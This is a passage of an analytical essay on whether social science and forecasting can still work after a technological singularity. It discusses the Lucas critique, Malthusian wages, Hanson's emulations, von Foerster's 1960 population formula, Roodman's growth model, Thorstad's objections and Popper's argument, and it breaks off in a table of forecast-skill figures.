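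Suppose 10,000 people are about to elect a mayor, and one of them makes 9,999 copies of herself the night before. If every copy may vote, she and her copies have 10,000 votes and everyone else together has 9,999. If only the original may vote, the town has to decide which one that is, when she and her copies all remember growing up there. The same difficulty arises with debts, marriages and prison sentences, and historians have no past case of copied people to consult.

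Vinge thought some notions of ethics would still apply after the singularity. He saw a hint of them in a rule he attributed to Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He also suggested that the speed of the connection between two minds might help determine where one self ends and another begins.

### Change that has no precedent

Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, a historian who works on the theory of history, calls this kind of break "unprecedented change". *History in Times of Unprecedented Change* distinguishes a change in a subject's condition from a change of the subject itself. When serfs became free labourers, for example, their condition changed but they were still people, so a historian could follow them from one state to the other. Enlightenment thinkers imagined the whole future this way, as the gradual improvement of humanity. In unprecedented change, a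 new subject replaces the old one. *History Begins in the Future* (Simon, 2019) treats the technological singularity as a prospect of this kind.

*Singularity and the Doomsday Clock* (2026), an opinion article in Fair Observer, draws a similar contrast. It says that the Renaissance, the Enlightenment and Modernism each overturned what people believed about themselves, but people were always the ones doing the studying, and the singularity would end that. The article gives no evidence that the result would be unforeseeable, and itself predicts that humans will become to AI what chickens are to humans.

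Simon (2020) goes further, claiming that whatever follows the point of no return is "no longer accessible for human reasoning" because people will no longer be in control. But people can predict many things they do not control. Astronomers calculate eclipses centuries ahead, and prisoners often know their guards' routine. A person who loses control can no longer foresee an outcome by deciding to bring it about, but may still be able to foresee it in other ways.

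Simon also does not try to show that such a break will occur. He writes that his argument does not depend on whether any of these futures comes about, because he is studying what Western societies have found believable since the Second World War. His work is therefore good evidence that many people expect a rupture, but it shows hardly anything about what they could know after it.

He also complains that his colleagues fit each new thing into their old categories until it no longer looks challenging. He asks them to make new concepts instead, which presupposes that they can. One of his examples is *The Last Utopia* (2010), in which the historian Samuel Moyn argues that human rights, as people now understand them, date from the 1970s and did not grow out of Greek philosophy or the Enlightenment. Moyn still explains why they appeared when they did, citing the collapse of earlier utopias. So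 historians can explain something new without a continuous story, although Moyn had the advantage of writing afterwards.

### A regularity that failed when governments used it

All these writers rely on the idea that a regularity holds only as long as its conditions do. The economist Robert Lucas stated it precisely in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), and economists now call his argument the Lucas critique.

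His best-known target was the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In the 1960s many economists believed, from long runs of data, that a government could have less unemployment if it accepted more inflation. Suppose that the true relation is

u = u* − a(π − πᵉ),

where u is the unemployment rate, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expect. The constant u* is the rate at which unemployment settles when people's expectations are correct, and a measures how much surprise inflation reduces it. Firms that see their prices rising faster than they expected take on more workers.

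Let u* be 5% and a be 0.5, and suppose that inflation has averaged 2% for so long that everybody expects it. In a year when inflation happens to reach 6%, unemployment is 5 − 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 3%. An economist who plots many such years will find a dependable trade-off. The government then acts on it by keeping inflation at 6% every year. People come to expect 6%, the bracket shrinks to zero, and unemployment goes back to 5%, so the government's attempt to use the trade-off has made it disappear.

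Something like this happened in the United States. Between 1965 and 1975, inflation rose from 1.6% to 9.1%, but unemployment also rose, from 4.5% to 8.5%. A jump in the price of oil was partly responsible, so the decade is imperfect evidence. Still, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had worked out which condition the trade-off depended on, and this let them predict in the late 1960s that it would not last.

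Lucas recommended building models on things that a change of policy leaves alone, which he took to be people's tastes and the available technology. The singularity is harder to handle than a new central banker because it would transform the technology and, if machines replaced people as the main decision-makers, the tastes as well. In that case, Lucas's models would have nothing fixed to build on. But his critique does not show that every pattern fails when conditions change, or that the new pattern is unknowable. Anyone who knows the equation above can calculate unemployment under both policies.

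### English wages before and after 1800

A much larger change of conditions has already happened once. In England around 1450, after repeated plagues, there were about 2 million people. By 1600 there were about 4 million, and the wage index that Henry Phelps Brown and Sheila Hopkins published in 1956 suggests that a building worker's pay bought roughly half as much. The usual explanation is that more people had to live off the same land. If N is the population and A stands for how much the land and tools can produce, the real wage w over that period fits

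w = A / N

with A constant. Population doubles and wages halve.

A forecaster in 1801 who knew that England's population would grow from 8.7 million to 30.5 million by 1901, or 3.5 times as many people, would have used the rule to predict that wages would fall to 29% of their 1801 level. In fact wages at least doubled, so the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about seven. Thomas Malthus had published his explanation of the old pattern in 1798, just as it was ending.

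The forecaster's equation can still hold if A is allowed to grow. Wages then grow at the rate of A minus the rate of population growth. Before 1800, A grew so slowly that changes in population usually determined whether wages rose or fell. In the nineteenth century population grew by about 1.3% a year and wages by about 0.7%, so A must have grown by about 2%. (The true figure was probably lower, because factories need little land and Britain imported much of its food, so population growth no longer held wages down as much.) The forecaster wrongly assumed that A would stay constant. But no one in 1801 could have worked out the 2% figure from the equation alone, so people may know the right form of a regularity and still be unable to make the forecast they want.

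Other regularities held up much better through industrialisation. In 1699 Charles Davenant published an estimate, usually credited to Gregory King, that a harvest 10% below normal raised the price of grain by 30%, and a harvest 50% below normal raised it by 450%. In 1973 and 1974, Arab oil producers cut their output and the price of oil nearly quadrupled within months, although the world had lost less than a tenth of its supply. Almost everything about the economy had changed in between, but a small shortage of something people couldn't easily do without still raised its price sharply. The forecast Clark passed on, that demand from AI systems will raise the price of computers, relies on the same regularity.

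In 1825, the actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that an adult's risk of dying rises by about the same percentage with every year of age, which means it doubles roughly every eight years. This pattern still approximately holds, even though average lifespans have about doubled since then.

Gompertz's law has outlasted the Malthusian pattern by two centuries, but it would be useless for predicting what a program that does not age will do. Industrialisation replaced people's tools and left their bodies and minds much as they were. A regularity that survived industrialisation therefore does not depend on a particular technology, but it may still depend on human nature. Testing that would require actors who are not human.

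There is some evidence of that kind for prices. In experiments that John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and colleagues published in 1981, rats pressed levers to get root beer or an alcohol-free cocktail mix. When the researchers required more presses for one of the drinks, and adjusted the total number of presses available so that the rats were no worse off, the rats drank less of that drink and more of the other. Responding to scarcity evidently does not require a human mind or any understanding of prices.

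### Max More's surge

The philosopher Max More, commenting on Vinge in 1998, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He doubted that the old rules would quickly stop applying, even if superintelligence arrived suddenly. A superintelligence that wanted to change the world would need money, and it would have to work with companies, governments, other machines and ordinary people, mostly at their pace. It would also have to run experiments and wait for the results. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise around the machines.

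Electricity had followed the same course. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still drove less than 5% of American factory machinery. The large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after manufacturers had redesigned their factories.

More's point can be put as a formula. Suppose that a fraction s of a project's time goes on things that faster thinking cannot shorten, such as waiting for a permit or for a crop to grow. If the thinking becomes k times faster, the whole project becomes

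1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times faster. With s at 20% and k at 1,000, the project speeds up only about fivefold. For somebody trying to foresee the next few years, that is good news, since institutions whose habits are well known would set most of the pace.

But s could fall below 20%. A superintelligence would have good reason to rearrange its projects to avoid waiting, for example by dealing with other machines instead of people. If it reduced s to 1%, the same thousandfold increase in thinking speed would make the project about 91 times faster. As More accepted, the pace would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. His argument therefore gives a reason to trust existing social knowledge early in a transition, but less reason the longer the transition goes on. It also depends on the machines needing human cooperation, and Yudkowsky assumed in his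 essay that they would not.

### Hanson's society of copies

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson tests whether social science applies to new kinds of minds. He supposes that engineers learn to scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer, and he calls such a copy an em, short for emulation. He then applies standard results from economics, psychology, engineering and other fields to work out what a world of ems would be like.

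Hanson's reasoning about wages shows the method. Suppose that an em does work worth $10 an hour and that the computer it runs on costs $1 an hour. Anyone who makes another copy gains $9 an hour, so people keep making copies. Each new worker adds to the competition for jobs, and wages fall until they barely cover the $1. This Malthusian pattern ended in England because productivity began to grow faster than population could push wages down. Hanson expects the em economy to double in about a month, but the number of ems could double far faster than that, so Malthus's theory would apply again and wages would fall to near subsistence.

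Much of the rest follows from how easily ems can be copied. Most ems descend from a few hundred unusually productive people, because employers would rather copy the best worker than hire the second best. A busy em can copy itself for an afternoon's task, then end the copy or retire it to a slower, cheaper computer. Typical ems think roughly a thousand times faster than humans, and they crowd into hot, dense cities because distance delays their conversations. Ordinary humans can no longer earn a living by working, and those who own property live off it.

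These are informative statements about a world with minds unlike any in history, so if Hanson has good reasons for them, they count against the strong claim. But they assume that ems arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, and that nobody yet understands brains well enough to redesign them. The second assumption matters a good deal because it keeps the ems human. They fall in love, seek status and get tired, so Hanson can still use what psychologists know.

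Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on his blog in 2016, wrote that Hanson emphasizes how much the ems resemble modern people, and compared the scenario with a bleaker one in which economic growth continues regardless of what happens to the people in the economy. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, objected that the people in charge would choose docile workers to copy, and that ems would be closer to slaves than to citizens. Caplan and Hanson were trained in the same discipline and agreed on the premises, yet they disagreed about whether the ems would be free, so standard social science leaves some of the most important facts about such a world open.

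Hanson also assumed that brain emulations, or ems, would come first, but the most capable machines of 2026 were trained on data, and nobody has emulated a human brain. His claims about psychology therefore have a much weaker basis for these machines than for ems. The part of his analysis that depends only on copying is better supported, because these machines can also be copied. OpenAI, for example, set as many as 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem without having to recruit that many mathematicians.

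### Forecasters who need history to get there

People who say that history will stop being a guide generally use history to show that the singularity is coming. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) examined the assumptions behind long-term predictions about AI and found that many are not technical. They argue that anyone who expects human-level AI to transform society soon must believe that intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, that technology will keep improving exponentially, and that the historical process stays much the same over long periods. Vinge, for instance, argued that governments could not stop the singularity because each advance in automation gives too great a competitive advantage. The evidence for this claim about how people and states behave is historical.

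A forecaster can consistently rely on a regularity up to a certain date and expect it to fail afterwards. But the forecaster needs some reason to choose that date, and Fisher and Severini doubt that long-run history provides one. They criticise the sceptics just as strongly. Theodore Modis, who criticises exponential forecasts and prefers curves that level off, fitted one to internet use in the early 2000s and expected the share of users to settle at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92%.

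Some of their argument is out of date. They wrote in January 2025 that there was no scientific answer to whether non-biological intelligence is possible. Since then, AI systems have settled mathematical problems that specialists had been unable to solve for decades. Philosophers may still ask whether that is real intelligence, but the answer hardly matters to a forecast of how the machines will affect society. The assumption about history has no more support now than it had when they wrote.

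In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) considers the period before the technology arrives. He discusses scenarios of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over work, culture and government, and objects that society slides towards disaster in them with hardly any opposition. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He expects similar resistance to AI, and expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to oppose that resistance.

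He also draws on the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Beliefs about a coming singularity could have similar effects. Jedlička's "social singularity" is a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of superintelligence, whether or not superintelligence ever appears. If the alarm led governments to halt AI development, the prediction would turn out false because people had believed it.

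Fisher and Severini describe the opposite effect. When companies and states believe that human-level AI is inevitable, each wants to build it first, and their race helps to make the belief true. The two papers show why it is unusually hard to forecast the singularity without influencing it. People react to the forecast, as they reacted to steady inflation in Lucas's example, and nobody has an equation to predict which reaction will be stronger.

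Jedlička's mechanisms have a sound basis in one respect, because the people who riot, vote and withdraw their savings before a singularity are ordinary human beings. However, the mechanisms are of little help in predicting when events will happen. He concedes that revolutions and other upheavals regularly surprise even the people who take part in them. Some of the mechanisms would also have opposite effects. People may grow attached to AI companions and defend them, or feel that AI threatens their freedom and fight it. He does not say under what conditions one would outweigh the other, so a wide range of outcomes would be consistent with his account.

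### Which knowledge depends on human nature?

Different kinds of social knowledge depend on different conditions. The table orders them roughly from most to least dependent on human nature.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human biology | An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years | The actors have bodies that age |
| Human psychology | People resist when they think someone is taking away a freedom | The actors have human minds, or close copies of them |
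| Institutions for separate persons | Each person has one vote | One can count the actors and tell them apart |
| Prices | A poor harvest makes grain dearer | Something is scarce, and the actors trade for it |
| Game theory | Two rivals may fight although both would prefer a deal | There are at least two agents, and their goals conflict |
| Selection | Whatever copies itself faster becomes more common | Things copy themselves, at different rates |

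The boundaries are not sharp. Machines that learn from human writing may pick up some human habits of thought, so psychology could partly carry over, though nobody yet knows how much. Everything in the table also continues to apply to relations among humans, as long as humans exist. Michael Nielsen suggested in 1998 that superintelligent machines might occupy a niche that people do not compete for, in which case large areas of human life would stay as predictable as before.

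Yudkowsky's claim that no principle survives is too strong for the lower rows. Selection operates on bacteria and on computer viruses, and scarcity changed the behaviour of rats. If many machines compete for limited electricity, people can reasonably expect electricity to be expensive and the machines that secure more of it to multiply. They would be wrong only if there were a single agent or no shortage, and each of these specific possibilities can be considered separately.

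Most of what people want to know belongs near the top, such as whether their children will have work, whether anyone will respect their property and whether the machines will treat them kindly. Someone who understands scarcity can predict that whatever remains scarce will be valuable. But they can't predict whether people will own any of it without also knowing who makes the rules about ownership and what those rule-makers want.

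## Can accelerating growth set a date after which prediction ends?

Some writers have tried to date the end of prediction by fitting a curve to the history of a quantity such as world population or economic output, then extending it to infinity. They do this without describing how machines will think or what rules they will make. Mathematicians call the point where the curve reaches infinity a finite-time singularity, and the equation gives no meaningful value after it.

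### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity x grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage every year:

dx/dt = ax, which gives x = x₀e^(at).

A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double, about 35 years at 2% a year, and it is finite at every date. Tim Tyler argues in *The Singularity is Nonsense* that an exponential curve has no special point, because every part of it looks like every other part.

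In hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises as the quantity gets bigger. In the simplest case it is proportional to x:

dx/dt = ax².

Dividing by x² and integrating gives

x = 1/(a(T − t)),

where T is a date that depends on the starting size. As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks to zero and x goes to infinity. Each doubling takes half of the time that is left. If T is 200 years away, x doubles in 100 years, then in 50, then in 25, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 200 years.

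Walsh (2016) notes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that many people who expect a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity. Some do argue for hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite at a finite date. In *Against The Singularity*, Tyler quotes an advocate who starts from computing speeds that double every two years. The advocate argues that once AI systems do the research, each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next one takes a year, the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite four years after machines match people. Tyler objects, as Max More did, that research also needs experiments. Computers also do a great deal of chip design already, so the two-year trend includes some of this feedback.

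Walsh also objects that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line if one measures intelligence on a logarithmic scale. Taking logarithms does not remove a hyperbolic singularity, but taking the reciprocal does. If x follows the formula above, 1/x falls along a straight line and reaches zero at T without anything becoming infinite. A head count is the obvious scale for population, but intelligence has no equally obvious scale, so a date on which it becomes infinite may depend on how someone chose to measure it.

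### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast of this kind is in *Doomsday*, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. They observed that crowding slows the growth of most species because animals compete for food and space. But people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might make life easier for each of its members, and its growth rate would then rise with its size.

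They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the formula

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula is nearly the simple hyperbola. Its results typically differed from the population estimates by about 7%. It puts the infinity at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, a Friday and von Foerster's birthday. Naming the day was a joke, since the date had a margin of error of 5.5 years. The forecast was also conditional. According to the paper's subtitle, population would approach infinity if it went on growing as it had for two thousand years.

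The table compares the formula with what happened.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Annual growth implied by the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% |

The date has now passed. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gave a projection of 8.2 billion people for July 2026.

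*Another Doomsday?* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the formula did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that population fell below its predictions only in about 1993. But the growth rate had already peaked in 1963, at a little over 2% a year, according to *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026), and by 2020 it was below 1%. Population had been above the formula's predictions, so it took three decades to fall below them, and anyone who checked only the totals in 1985 would have thought that the old pattern still held.

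The fit failed because it assumed that greater prosperity would always produce more people, but people had fewer children as they grew richer. IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, which summarises United Nations figures, gives 3.3 births per woman in 1990 and 2.3 now. Von Foerster and colleagues had recommended families of slightly more than two children, and thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to set up a control mechanism to achieve this. Most of the world has since come close to that family size without such a mechanism.

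### A breakdown in the equation

Tyler argues that a model's breakdown is a problem with the model, not an event in the future. Von Foerster's formula also breaks down when run backwards, since it implies that the population was a single person about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe. People readily conclude that the formula does not apply to the distant past, and they should likewise conclude from the infinity in 2026 that it does not apply at that date. Hut made the same point about physics with his example of the collapsing atom.

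Some infinities come only from treating growth as perfectly smooth. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, show that if growth happens in separate steps, as births and inventions do, the same rule never reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows at 2% a year, and its percentage growth rate then rises in proportion to its size. The smooth equation gives infinity in year 50. Adding the growth once a year gives about 18 in year 50 and about 7,000 in year 56. Growth in steps is still explosive, but the quantity stays finite, so one can go on calculating it past the supposed end of prediction.

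A weaker interpretation is that the infinity is a sign of a great change around its date. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, call singularities idealisations that foreshadow an abrupt change of regime. They thought the slowdown in population growth since about 1970 might be the start of such a change. Bellina and colleagues doubt that the date shows when growth will slow, because these models leave out the limits that would slow it. The population record supports their doubt, since the growth rate began to fall 63 years before the supposed singularity.

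The predicted date also changes with the data and the curve used. Johansen and Sornette got 2078 from a simple fit to population, and 2052 ± 10 from a fit that allowed for oscillations. The second range does not overlap with von Foerster's. Such margins measure how far the data scatter around a chosen curve and leave out the chance that the curve is wrong. On a simple hyperbola, the time left until the curve reaches infinity always equals one divided by the current growth rate. Annual growth of 2% in 1963 would have put that point 50 years away, in 2013, while growth of 1% in 2020 would have put it 100 years away, in 2120.

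Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the 2026 date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. Bellina and colleagues use these figures to illustrate the problem, but they misread the margins of error as forecasts, saying that Charlemagne would have projected a singularity 300 years ahead and Napoleon one 30 years ahead. Even on the correct reading, a forecaster in Charlemagne's time might have been wrong by centuries.

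Bellina and colleagues are more convincing when they warn against coincidences. An earlier fit to output per person put a singularity in 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008, and they regard that match as luck. The same caution applies to von Foerster's date of 2026, the year Musk and Altman announced that the singularity had arrived, because his formula contains nothing about computers.

### Hanson's growth modes

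In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Robin Hanson divided economic history into periods of steady exponential growth, or growth modes, separated by fairly sudden jumps. This model fits the history without growth becoming infinite.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
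| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 so far |

If another jump of similar size comes, the economy will grow 60 to 250 times faster. Hanson concludes that it would double in a week to a month, but dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. He adds that if each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next jump is overdue.

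He thinks that only something affecting nearly the whole economy could cause such a jump. Manufacturing makes up so little of a rich economy that even a revolution in it would not be enough. Wages, however, account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could replace most human labour might be enough, even if they were no cleverer than people.

A pattern based on two jumps is weak evidence, and Hanson's estimates have varied considerably. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he put the next doubling time between one month and four years. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he said the history "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. He would call it foolish either to be confident that the pattern will continue or to ignore it.

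Hanson did not expect such growth to end forecasting. He predicted that interest rates would rise to match the growth rate and that people would ship fewer goods over long distances. If the economy doubles every month, goods that spend a month at sea arrive in an economy twice the size of the one they left.

### Roodman's random histories

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) returned to a single accelerating curve but allowed for chance. He used estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE, when about 4 million people lived on the equivalent of $400 a year each, to 2019, when output was about $74 trillion. In his equation, growth can speed up as output rises, and random shocks represent events such as plagues and wars. He ran it thousands of times to produce alternative histories.

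Roodman had hoped that the shocks would make an infinity possible but not inevitable. Instead, nearly every run reached one. Starting from 2019, the median date was 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. His technical account, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026), still gives 2047.

The acceleration comes from reinvestment. Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation can add four units to each input, which makes six of each and an output of 36. The generation after that produces 1,764. Standard growth theory avoids this explosion by assuming that technology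 improves at a fixed rate however rich the economy becomes.

Roodman also tested how well his equation forecast output at each date from earlier data. Output was far higher than forecast in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and lower than forecast at every date since 1990. The recent misses matter most for the 2047 date, because they suggest that growth has already fallen below the curve, as population did. The early data are also poor. Roodman quotes the historians who compiled many of the population figures: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who appears to be Roodman wrote that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics may add little to informal debate.

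Roodman takes the infinite output in his model as a sign that the economy is unstable and could grow enormously or collapse, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources to the model and let growth deplete them, output shot upward and then crashed. Someone who saw only the rise could not have told which version of the model produced it.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Roodman thought AI was the most likely cause of another economic explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) doubts that machine intelligence could grow fast enough for long enough to cause a singularity. He considers the claim that hyperbolic growth will be sustained extraordinary and in need of correspondingly strong evidence, and he gives four other reasons for scepticism.

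One obstacle to accelerating growth is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Bottlenecks can also hold back a whole process, which is why More expected a surge and not a singularity. Physical limits are another obstacle, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Finally, ability has grown much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasts. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but Thorstad doubts that the intelligence of computers grew by as much.

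Others have answered the point about ideas. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson, then Roodman's colleague, argues that growth can accelerate despite diminishing returns if higher output leads to more people, who then find more ideas. The condition is easy to state. Let technology A grow at the percentage rate

cL / A^β,

where c is a constant, L is the amount of research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With L fixed, progress slows. If research effort grows in proportion to A, the rate becomes cA^(1−β), which keeps rising as long as β is less than 1. Thorstad accepts that Roodman and Davidson include diminishing returns in their models.

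His own figures give a rough β for computer chips. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip rose about 3 million-fold while research productivity fell eighteenfold, which makes β about 0.2. That is low enough for an explosion if research effort grew as fast as the chips improved. Research effort grew more slowly because people did most of the research, and nobody can double the number of human researchers every two years. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) argues that slower population growth broke the old feedback loop and that AI could restore it by turning money into researchers. Twice as much computing power can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, even if none becomes cleverer, so Thorstad's comparison of chips with intelligence does not rule out an explosion.

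Thorstad also invites his opponents to name a measure of ability that grows exponentially. The research group METR has since found that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. This meets his challenge for one kind of work, but exponential growth does not reach infinity on any date.

His points about bottlenecks and physical limits are harder to answer. Copies of an AI researcher still have to wait for experiments, factories and power stations. Walsh notes that a system could improve itself forever without getting far. If its first improvement adds 50% and each later one adds half as much as the last, its intelligence will never quite double. Limits of this kind rule out an infinite value on any date, but they still allow a few years of very fast growth. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear how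 much weight past trends deserve in judging whether that will happen.

### Can anyone forecast a fast-growing world?

Very fast growth can make some things easier to predict. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines somebody in 10,000 BCE trying to forecast when humans will reach space, cure a disease or automate fishing. Under hyperbolic growth, nearly all such achievements come close together at the end, so the forecaster could date them all to within a few percent just by estimating when growth will take off.

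Roodman's simulations partly support this. Started in 10,000 BCE, they give a median explosion date of 1527, about 500 years before his present estimate, an error of roughly 4% over 12,000 years. But one of the first twenty runs he plotted exploded by 3000 BCE and others had not exploded by 5000 CE, so an accurate forecast would also have required luck. People in 10,000 BCE also lacked the equation, and even with a correct date for spaceflight, they would not have known what a rocket was.

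Fast growth does shorten the horizon of some forecasts, measured in years. Suppose that an economist's forecasts about prices and products beat the base rate for three doublings of the economy. The economist's prediction horizon is 45 years if the economy doubles every 15 years, but only nine weeks if it doubles every three weeks. This fits the weak claim, but it assumes that the economist's knowledge goes out of date with each doubling. Faster growth would not make an astronomer's forecast of an eclipse any worse.

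On a true hyperbola, three doublings always take seven-eighths of the time remaining before T. The economist's horizon would therefore approach T without reaching it, and no such forecast could extend past T. But a quantity on this curve must double infinitely many times before T, which no real quantity can do, so fast growth by itself does not set a date after which prediction ends.

When growth slows, forecasts can again reach further ahead. The 1960 formula had no meaningful value for any year after 2026. United Nations demographers now expect population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, while the Census Bureau expects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092. Both forecasts could be wrong, since they depend on guesses about how many children people not yet born will want.

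## Has the future ever been predictable, and is AI making it less so?

Forecasters made large mistakes about population, wages and wars long before anyone built a computer, and some critics conclude that the unpredictability of a singularity would be nothing new. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for an early design for digital money, argued that if a singularity is a point past which people cannot predict, then the stock market and most aspects of the weather are singularities that never end. Since futurists already have a bad record, he asked what was supposed to be new about an unpredictable future.

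A reader replied that people who cannot predict share prices still have some idea of what the world will be like. Szabo doubted this, and asked how many people in the early 1950s had envisioned life after the sexual revolution, and how many in the 1440s had envisioned a society in which most people could read. Another reader agreed that the future had always been hard to predict, but thought that it now became baffling sooner. Somebody carried from 1600 to 1650 would have been less surprised than somebody carried from 1960 to 2010. Szabo's examples show that the future was already hard to predict centuries ago, but it could still be getting harder.

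Tyler thinks our ability to predict the future is improving. He sees no single horizon that could fall on a particular date, because different things become unpredictable at different distances into the future. Each horizon recedes as people approach it. He also expects the horizons to get further away over time, because data, models and computers are improving faster than the world is becoming more complicated, but he offers no measurements. Hanson's fog of possibilities is similar, though Hanson accepted that new kinds of minds might make the future somewhat harder to predict.

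In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a short essay he introduced as a "semi-crank pet notion", the statistician Cosma Shalizi identified the singularity with the industrial revolution and said it was over by the end of 1918. He argued that technology had grown exponentially and unpredictably, so that even geniuses could not extrapolate far ahead. Humanity's ecology, mentality and social organisation had changed beyond recognition. Vast inhuman systems for processing information had also appeared in the form of markets and bureaucracies, which calculate constantly without being intelligent in the way people are.

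The economist William Stanley Jevons illustrates the point about geniuses. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he calculated that if British coal consumption kept growing at 3.5% a year, it would reach about 2.6 billion tons in 1961. He knew the mines could never supply that much, so he concluded that growth would have to stop and that Britain's prosperity would suffer. As he expected, growth did stop. Coal output peaked in 1913, and in 1961 it was less than a tenth of his figure. But contrary to his prediction, Britain was much richer by then, partly because it had oil.

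If Shalizi is right, people have already lived through one singularity and could correctly predict some of what came after it, which counts against the strong claim. But his essay is a checklist and doesn't compare the two events in detail. Markets and bureaucracies are inhuman in some ways, but people staff them and human wants drive them, a condition that machines might remove.

### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

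The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general reason why history should be unpredictable at any date. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, takes it from the preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
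3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper was attacking writers who claimed to have found the laws of history, above all Karl Marx, who held that capitalism must collapse and give way to socialism. McDonough adds that Marx helped prevent his own prediction from coming true by publishing it, because capitalists could read about the weaknesses of their system and repair them.

The case for step 2 is that anyone who could state next century's discoveries today would already have made them. This argument applies to the content of a discovery, but people can predict other things about it, such as roughly when it will come or what it will make possible. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore forecast that a single chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975, about a thousand times as many as the chips of his day. He was right to within about a factor of two, although he did not know how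 engineers would do it.

Step 3 does not fully follow either, because discoveries influence some matters much more than others. Demographers can estimate how many 80-year-olds there will be in 2060, since all of them are alive now. Popper partly accepted this. He said his argument did not rule out every kind of social prediction, and that economists could predict that certain developments would occur under certain conditions.

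The argument applies to 1826 as much as to 2026, so it supports Szabo's view that unpredictability is nothing new. But it also suggests how AI could make the future less predictable. If machines speed up discovery tenfold, ten years' worth of unforeseeable knowledge will arrive in one year, and forecasts that depend on it will go out of date ten times as fast.

### How to measure a horizon

Whether that is happening is a question about measurement. Forecasters compare their error with the error of someone who only knows the base rate:

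skill = 1 − (forecast error / base-rate error).

Suppose that a kind of event happens half the time. Someone who always forecasts 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster whose own score is 0.15 has a skill of 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 0.4. Perfect forecasts would have a skill of 1. The prediction horizon is the distance at which skill falls to zero, as in these invented figures:

| Years ahead | Forecast error | Base-rate error | Skill |
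| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 0.25 | −0.12 |

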